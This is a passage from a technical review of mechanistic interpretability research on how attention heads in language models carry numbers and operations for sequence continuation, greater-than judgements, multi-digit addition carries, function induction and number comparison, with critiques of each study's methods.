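Xu concludes that the method carries over to other models but the particular circuits do not. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports more agreement between models, with successor heads and Name Movers appearing at similar points in training in Pythia models of different sizes. The two findings are compatible because the 2024 study covers only one model family. Heads with the same function could also develop at the same time but in different layers, and removing them could have different effects in models of different sizes.

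Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so it is unclear whether the differences come from the architecture, the training data or chance. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the same small model six times, changing only the random seed, and found a different set of heads for codeword recall each time. In one run, the task depended on four heads in layer 0, and removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 had little effect. Another run depended on the same four layer 0 heads, but removing four heads from layers 6 and 7 also cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%.

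Comparisons with GPT-2 Small need similar care. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* states that GPT-2 Small gets only 13% of the names prompts right, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it usually preferred the correct name by a wide margin. The discrepancy may be due to the models themselves, since the preprint used a reproduction trained on different data from OpenAI's original.

Xu proposes, based on the OLMoE results, that mixture-of-experts models of this size rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. The evidence includes the sequence and greater-than tasks, as well as the city task, where removing these heads lowered OLMoE's score by 37.6 points. But OLMo, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, dropped 32.0 points on the city task, and removing the heads improved OLMoE's accuracy on the names task by 26 points. Xu suggests testing the proposal on two other mixture-of-experts models,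 Mixtral and DBRX. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to the preprint or a replication of it.

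## Heads that carry operands in addition and comparison

To continue "1 2 3 4", a model needs the last number and the information that the numbers are rising by one. A sum such as "34 + 25 =" contains no sequence, but the model has to bring information about both numbers together at one position. For a comparison, the model also needs to know their order, because swapping the numbers changes the answer to "Is 1923 > 1987?" but doesn't change a sum. A head that copied only "1987" to the last position would be of little use unless something also marked it as the second number.

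### Greater-than in GPT-2 Small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a simpler case with only one relevant number. They gave GPT-2 Small the kind of sentence that Xu later used, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which needs an ending above 32. The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", and they excluded years such as 1700 that form a single token. If $Y$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ the probability of the ending $y$, their main measure is

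$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > Y} p_y - \sum_{y \le Y} p_y$$

GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would do well on this measure without reading the start year, so a second measure subtracts the probability of $Y-1$ from that of $Y+1$. It averaged 6.0%, which shows that the answer depends on the start year.

Hanna and colleagues' corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with "01". The replacement is still a number in the same place, so patching can reveal heads that carry the number but not heads that only mark it as a number. They used path patching backwards from the logits and found that MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. The MLPs cannot read the start year from the year's position in the prompt, so they next looked for heads that supply it. MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 relies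 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

At the last position, these heads attend to the "32". When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the heads' outputs, the start year was the most favoured token in the vocabulary. MLPs 9 and 10 instead favour the years above it, and MLP 11 favours roughly the next 50. The heads therefore seem to move the start year to the last position, where the MLPs turn it into a range of valid answers. When the rest of the model ran on "01" prompts, the circuit kept a probability difference of 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When only the circuit received "01" prompts, the difference was −36.6%.

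The evidence of copying may not apply to head 9.1, which mostly favours the next number and higher ones on Lan and colleagues' test. That bias would suit a greater-than task at least as well as copying would. The published plots show two other heads, labelled 7.11 and 8.10. Neither is in the circuit as listed, so they are probably 7.10 and 8.11 with the head numbers swapped. If so, the plots are not evidence about head 7.11 in the sequence circuits.

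Heads 5.5 and 6.9 may find the start year without anything having marked it as a number. They are induction heads, and the final "17" in the prompt matches an earlier "17" that came before "32". An induction head would attend to the "32" for this reason alone. Bhardia and colleagues later chose a yes-or-no question partly to avoid induction-like behaviour.

Only heads 9.1 and 8.8 belong to both the greater-than circuit and the numeral sequence circuit. Lan and colleagues compared their circuits with greater-than and found some overlap but more differences. Little can be inferred from the absence of head 1.5, because the corruption preserves the token's type. The absence of head 4.4 is unsurprising because the prompt contains no sequence. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that removing heads that attend to the start year caused a large drop in performance. This supports the mover role but does not show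 what those heads write.

### When the operands reach the last token

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave a similar account of two-operand arithmetic in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. Attention carries information about the operands to the last token, and later MLPs at that position produce the result. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer model trained only to add. Its heads attend to pairs of digits with the same place value in the two numbers, and the model works on the answer digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different digits. The model's small size makes it easier to see which digits each head brings together, but its training did not require it to distinguish numbers from words.

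Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, measured when this transfer ends in Llama-3-8B. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+456 =", with operands up to 999 and sums from 200 to 999. Llama-3's tokenizer has a single token for each of these numbers, so each operand occupies one position and the model answers in one token. The model was right about 99% of the time.

Yan took two prompts with different sums and copied the residual stream from the first into the second, either at the last position only or at every position except the last. Yan counted the copy as successful only if the model then answered with the first prompt's sum.

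| Layers at which Yan copied the stream | Last position only | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 and later | 100% | about 0% |

The information the model needs thus moves to the last position between the end of layer 16 and the end of layer 17. Yan also zeroed the output of every attention layer from a chosen layer onwards. At least 99.9% of the answers were still correct when the zeroing started at layer 18, but almost none were when it started at layer 17. The layer 17 result contradicts Yan's statement that attention is dispensable from layer 17 on. It fits the patching results better than that statement does, since something in layer 17 has to move the information. The main text numbers the layers from 1 and the appendix from 0, which might explain the discrepancy.

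If layer 17 does make the decisive transfer, the search for the movers narrows to 32 heads. Yan did not try to identify them, and the patching does not establish what they move. They might carry both operands. Or an earlier head could have brought the first operand to the position of the second, or to the equals sign, and the model could have added the two there, so that the layer 17 heads move a finished sum. The patching copies all the earlier positions together, so it gives the same result in both cases.

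A more selective patch could separate these cases. Suppose the source prompt is "300+150" and the target is "200+450", and we copy activations from source to target only at the first operand's position, just before layer 17. If the model answers "750", the first operand was still moving to the last token as a separate number. If it still answers "650", the model had already copied the information it uses from that position. Feucht and colleagues found that in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, an MLP in layer 18 does the calculation after both inputs have arrived, which makes the first outcome more likely.

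#### The digits after the move

Yan mainly studied what the last position contains after the transfer. To find a direction for a tens digit of 5, for example, Yan averaged the residual streams of prompts whose sums have that digit and subtracted the average over the other prompts. One can then try to change an answer of "423" to "453" by subtracting the direction for a tens digit of 2 and adding the one for 5.

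These edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit, but largely failed when they came from sums with a different hundreds digit. For the sum of the two ones digits, directions for the same value in different contexts had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 at layer 17 but only 0.41 at layer 28. Fitting a rotation to each pair of contexts raised the similarity to at least 0.99 and made the edits work again, which random rotations did not do.

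A search for mover heads that write a single fixed direction for "5" might therefore miss a head whose output depends on the neighbouring digit, at least in the later layers, where the directions diverge. The results apply only to three-digit sums in one model.

### Heads that supply the carry

Mistral-7B splits numbers into single digits and has to write the leading digit of a sum first. It therefore needs to know about carries before it has written the digits that produce them. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the digits in place $i$, counted from the left, the answer digit is

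$$z_i = (x_i + y_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

where the carry $c_i$ is 1 if the next pair of digits adds up to more than 9, and 0 if it adds up to less than 9. If the next pair adds up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the pair after that, and so on. In 35556 + 24447, three pairs in a row add up to 9, so only the last pair reveals that the answer starts with 6. Changing the final 7 to a 2 gives 59998, which starts with 5.

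In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that move information about the carry. They paired problems that differed in whether there was a carry, then copied one head's value vector from one problem to the other at the digit that determines the carry. This tests what the head takes from that digit while leaving its attention unchanged. When the next pair of digits determined the carry, copying a single value vector could raise the probability of the carried answer by 52 percentage points in Mistral-7B. When the pair after that determined it, the largest effect was about 2 points.

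Heads 20.30 and 17.25 were the two most important in the first case. From the last position, heads like these attend to the two digits just to the right of the place the model is working on, and their attention moves along as the model writes the answer. To test them, the researchers set these attention weights to zero, and did the same to random heads in the same layers as a control. The table shows accuracy on problems where the next pair of digits produces a carry.

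| Model | Intact | Top two heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

In each model, at least 97.8% of the changed answers were what the model would give if it ignored the carry. This is unusually specific evidence that the heads are movers, bringing the digits that determine the carry, or a summary of them, to the last position. The digits being added evidently get there by another route, because the errors would have been more varied if the heads supplied those digits too.

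#### Raising accuracy on 20-digit sums

The regular attention pattern breaks down on longer chains of nines. With a chain of length four, as in 35556 + 24447, Mistral-7B correctly answered only 30% of problems with a carry, compared with 80% of similar problems without one. The model seems to omit the carry when it fails to detect it. Adding 0.6 to the attention weights on the deciding digits raised accuracy from 30% to 42%, but for a chain of length ten, only from 17.9% to 19.2%. Misplaced attention is therefore only part of the problem, and Wang, Chen and colleagues think that the value vectors also lose information about the carry.

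They then corrected the heads while the model was writing its answer. At each digit, a program calculated from the operands whether a carry was due. If no carry was due, the program blocked the top two heads from attending to the next pair. If one was, it made the two heads that had mattered most for chains of that length attend more to the pair where the carry arose. They tested 9,000 random problems for each length.

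| Digits in each operand | Mistral-7B alone | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 38.2% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| 60 | 0% | 0.2% |

The rise from 3% to 38% at 20 digits is evidence that these heads control the carry. It should not count as a gain in the model's own ability to add, because the program solves the part of the problem that is hard for the model. The result also indicates how much of the failure has other causes, since most errors on long numbers arise when the model adds digits from different places, which the intervention does not correct.

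#### Separate detection and target heads

Gemma-2-2B showed the clearest division between detecting and moving after fine-tuning on a dataset in which 60% of the problems had long chains, with or without a carry. It kept its old mechanism for short chains and developed two new kinds of head for long ones. A "detection head" attends from a digit of the second number to the matching digit of the first, before the equals sign appears. A "target head" attends from the last position to the digit where the carry arises, such as the 7 in 233331 + 366671.

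Wang, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the detection head helps determine whether each pair exceeds 9, and that the target head uses this information to find the right digit. Zeroing the detection head disrupted the target head's attention, which is consistent with this hypothesis. On chains of length four, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 55.4% without the detection head, to 51.6% without the target head and to 44.1% without either. When random heads were removed instead, accuracy was 99.1%. Results were similar in a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

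Removing both heads does little more damage than removing one, which suggests that they work in sequence. The change in the target head's attention is more informative, because this measurement is missing for heads 1.5 and 7.11 in GPT-2 Small. However, the detection head finds a property of two digits together, and the fine-tuned models still failed on chains longer than those in training. There is also no evidence that the pre-trained models contain the same pair of heads.

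### Heads that carry "+1"

In the sums so far, the plus sign specifies the whole operation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) made a model work out part of the operation from examples. Their prompts contain false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and end with "3+3=". The model has to answer "7", the ordinary sum plus one. In their initial tests, they kept the right answer out of the examples so that a head could not succeed by copying it.

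They traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 9B by comparing these prompts with true sums. The operands are the same in both versions, so the comparison reveals components that carry the extra "+1" rather than the numbers to be added. Path patching led them to three groups of heads:

- previous-token heads, which attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it;
- function induction heads, which attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the examples;
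- consolidation heads in the last two layers, which seem to combine information from several sources.

Ye and colleagues propose that the model has already computed "2" by the time it reaches the equals sign in "1+1=3". The previous-token heads detect the mismatch with the "3", and the function induction heads bring that information to the final sum. Patching shows that the previous-token heads affect the values of the function induction heads, so the signal seems to become part of what the later heads carry. In the fine-tuned addition model, the signal instead changes where the later head attends.

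With 16 examples, the intact model was right 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on the true sums reduced accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum in every case. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The ablated model could still add, so the operands must have reached the last position through other components.

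A head that carried the finished answer "7" could also produce this result, since on true sums it would carry "6". To test what the six heads and three weaker ones write, the researchers added the heads' outputs to a run on a simpler prompt, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model normally repeats the last number. If $x$ is the number the model would repeat, head 39.7 mainly raised $x+1$, head 32.1 raised digits above $x$, head 24.9 lowered $x$ and head 28.6 lowered $x-1$. Adding all nine outputs together made $x+1$ the preferred answer.

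An output that encoded "7" would favour "7" for every $x$, so a fixed vector that shifts each $x$ to the next number must interact with the $x$ already in the residual stream, probably through later layers. This argument holds only if the added output does not depend on $x$. Results with other offsets are consistent with the argument. When the examples were off by two, or by a negative amount, the heads' effects changed to match, and head 25.13 seemed to specialise in shifts of two in either direction.

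A successor head takes its number from the token it attends to, whereas a function induction head attends to earlier answers and supplies a change to a number that comes from elsewhere. If the same outputs do work for every number, function induction heads can still fairly be called "movers", but they move an operation rather than a number.

The mechanism is not very flexible. In base 8, 13 + 35 is 50, so a model that first computes the decimal sum, 48, has to change both digits. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples of base-8 addition, and it made both changes in only 16% of problems like this one. When they ablated the six heads, it never changed either digit, so those heads evidently supply the adjustments it does make. The model seems to apply a constant shift more reliably than one that depends on the digits.

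### Heads that write the result of a comparison

Bhardia and colleagues asked six models questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Each model was right at least 98% of the time. They corrupted each prompt by swapping the two numbers, which changes the answer without introducing new digits. They then patched each head's output at the last position and scored how much this recovered the original prediction, with 1 meaning full recovery.

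| Model | Top head | Score | Second head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

They conclude that a few heads in the Qwen models compute a "greater than" signal, while Llama and Gemma distribute the computation over many components. The patching scores support a distributed computation in Gemma but not in Llama, where the top head stands out from the second more clearly than in any Qwen model.

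The evidence that Qwen and Llama differ therefore comes mainly from principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The researchers plotted the outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the first component separated prompts with the answer "Yes" from those with "No". When they plotted the residual stream along its two leading components, the two groups were mixed at the input to layer 24 but separate at the input to layer 25. They infer that the heads create the signal and do not just amplify an existing one. In Llama, the groups were already separate at layer 13, two layers before its top head.

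#### What two principal components can miss

The inference is weak because the first two components show only where the vectors vary most. Suppose the digits of the two numbers move the residual stream by about 10 units in each of two directions, while the answer moves it by 1 unit in a third, one way for "Yes" and the other way for "No". The first two components then follow the digits, and the plot shows the "Yes" and "No" cases mixed in a single cloud, even though the sign of the third coordinate always gives the answer. A head that read this third direction and multiplied it by 30 would produce well-separated outputs without comparing the numbers itself.

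Likewise, a signal might become visible earlier in Llama than in another model family because it is stronger relative to other variation, not because it arises earlier. A linear probe trained on some number pairs and tested on others would be a fairer test because it can use any direction in the residual stream.

The study's path patching also suggests that relevant information arrives before layer 24. Replacing what head 20.12 passes to 24.5 gave a score of 0.15, and replacing what it passes to 24.7 gave 0.10. Head 20.12 could carry the digits, information about which number came first, or an early version of the answer. If it carries an early answer, the layer 24 heads are amplifiers after all. The researchers describe a similar structure in all the Qwen models they tested, but in Qwen3-4B no connection between heads scored above 0.02.

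Adding the first component of a head's output back into the model at various strengths shifted the preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion, and often reversed the answer. This is good evidence that the component affects the decision. But a head that only amplified the result would produce the same effect, so the experiment does not show where the comparison takes place.

One could test whether head 24.5 writes a result or carries operands by replacing its output on "Is 1987 > 1923?" with its output on "Is 8211 > 3054?". Both answers are "Yes", so the replacement should leave the prediction almost unchanged if the head writes only the result, but would supply the wrong digits if it carries operands. The researchers did not report such a test. Swapping the two numbers is not a substitute because it changes both the result and the position of each operand.

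The choice of numbers could also make the computation look simpler than it is. Two four-digit numbers drawn uniformly at random have different first digits in 8 out of 9 cases. Patching at the first digit of each number had a measurable effect for numbers of every length tested. The head scores may therefore mostly reflect how the models compare leading digits, and pairs that share a first digit, such as 1923 and 1987, need a separate test.

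### Removing sequence heads from an arithmetic model

None of these studies was designed to test whether arithmetic uses the heads that continue sequences. However, Lan and colleagues included arithmetic when they removed whole sequence circuits from Llama-2-7B, about 80 to 90 heads at a time. The table shows how often the model failed on 50 problems of each kind. The first column of figures gives the average for 50 random sets of heads.

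| Problem | 100 random heads | Month heads | Numeral heads | Number-word heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one-digit numbers | 15.6% | 92% | 62% | 46% |
| Subtracting one-digit numbers | 12.4% | 74% | 72% | 46% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 32.8% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 20% | 94% | 96% | 92% |

They take this as a sign that sequence continuation, addition and subtraction share circuits. The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, but the experiment does not show that any head plays the same role in sequence continuation and arithmetic. The search kept heads whose loss impaired sequence continuation, whatever the reason. Some of them may attend to the previous token or help the model read text in general, and removing these would damage arithmetic too. Such heads may also be concentrated in certain layers, and the random sets did not match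 that distribution.

On single-digit addition, removing the month heads did far more harm than removing the numeral heads, which also suggests that the harm did not come from losing heads that handle numerals. Removing the random sets of heads made the model fail on nearly a third of double-digit additions, so even quite unspecific damage impairs it on these sums.

Without the month heads, the model could still produce a numbered list when asked for the months of the year, but it repeated some months and jumped from May to August. With 86 random heads removed instead, it kept the right order in 47 of 50 trials, which suggests that the selected heads contribute something to order. A test on problems with neither numbers nor sequences would have shown how much of the damage was general. The 16 heads common to all three circuits would also have been a better set to remove than the full 80 to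 90.

#### Three heads on date problems

Lan and colleagues removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 and tested the model on questions about dates as well as months. The intact model had solved all of these problems. The last column gives the average for random sets.

| Problem | Problems tested | Failures without the three heads | Failures without three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which month it will be after a number of months | 43 | 37.2% | 12.6% |
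| Which date it will be after a number of days | 41 | 24.4% | 9.2% |

The effects are much smaller than those of removing whole circuits, but they are easier to interpret because over 99% of the heads remain. The percentages correspond to 16 months and 10 dates, compared with averages of about 5 and 4 for random heads. The wrong dates were often close. When asked for the date 26 days after August 19, the model answered "September 12th" instead of "September 14th", so it evidently kept most of the information it needed but lost some precision.

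Lan and colleagues call this relatively weak evidence. The model had solved fewer than half of the 100 problems of each type to begin with, so its correct answers may have been easy to disturb. They also report that the model could still answer correctly when one of the three heads was missing. Either the other two can make up for the loss, which would fit poorly with the separate roles of detecting members and producing successors, or the model has backups elsewhere.

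Other studies of Llama-2-7B identified heads that are not among Lan and colleagues' three sequence heads, though some could belong to the larger circuits. Blocking heads 15.15 and 13.23 made the model ignore carries, and Ye and colleagues found function induction heads in layers 29 to 31. Removing the three sequence heads and the two carry heads separately, on the same ordinary sums, would test more directly whether counting and addition depend on the same components.
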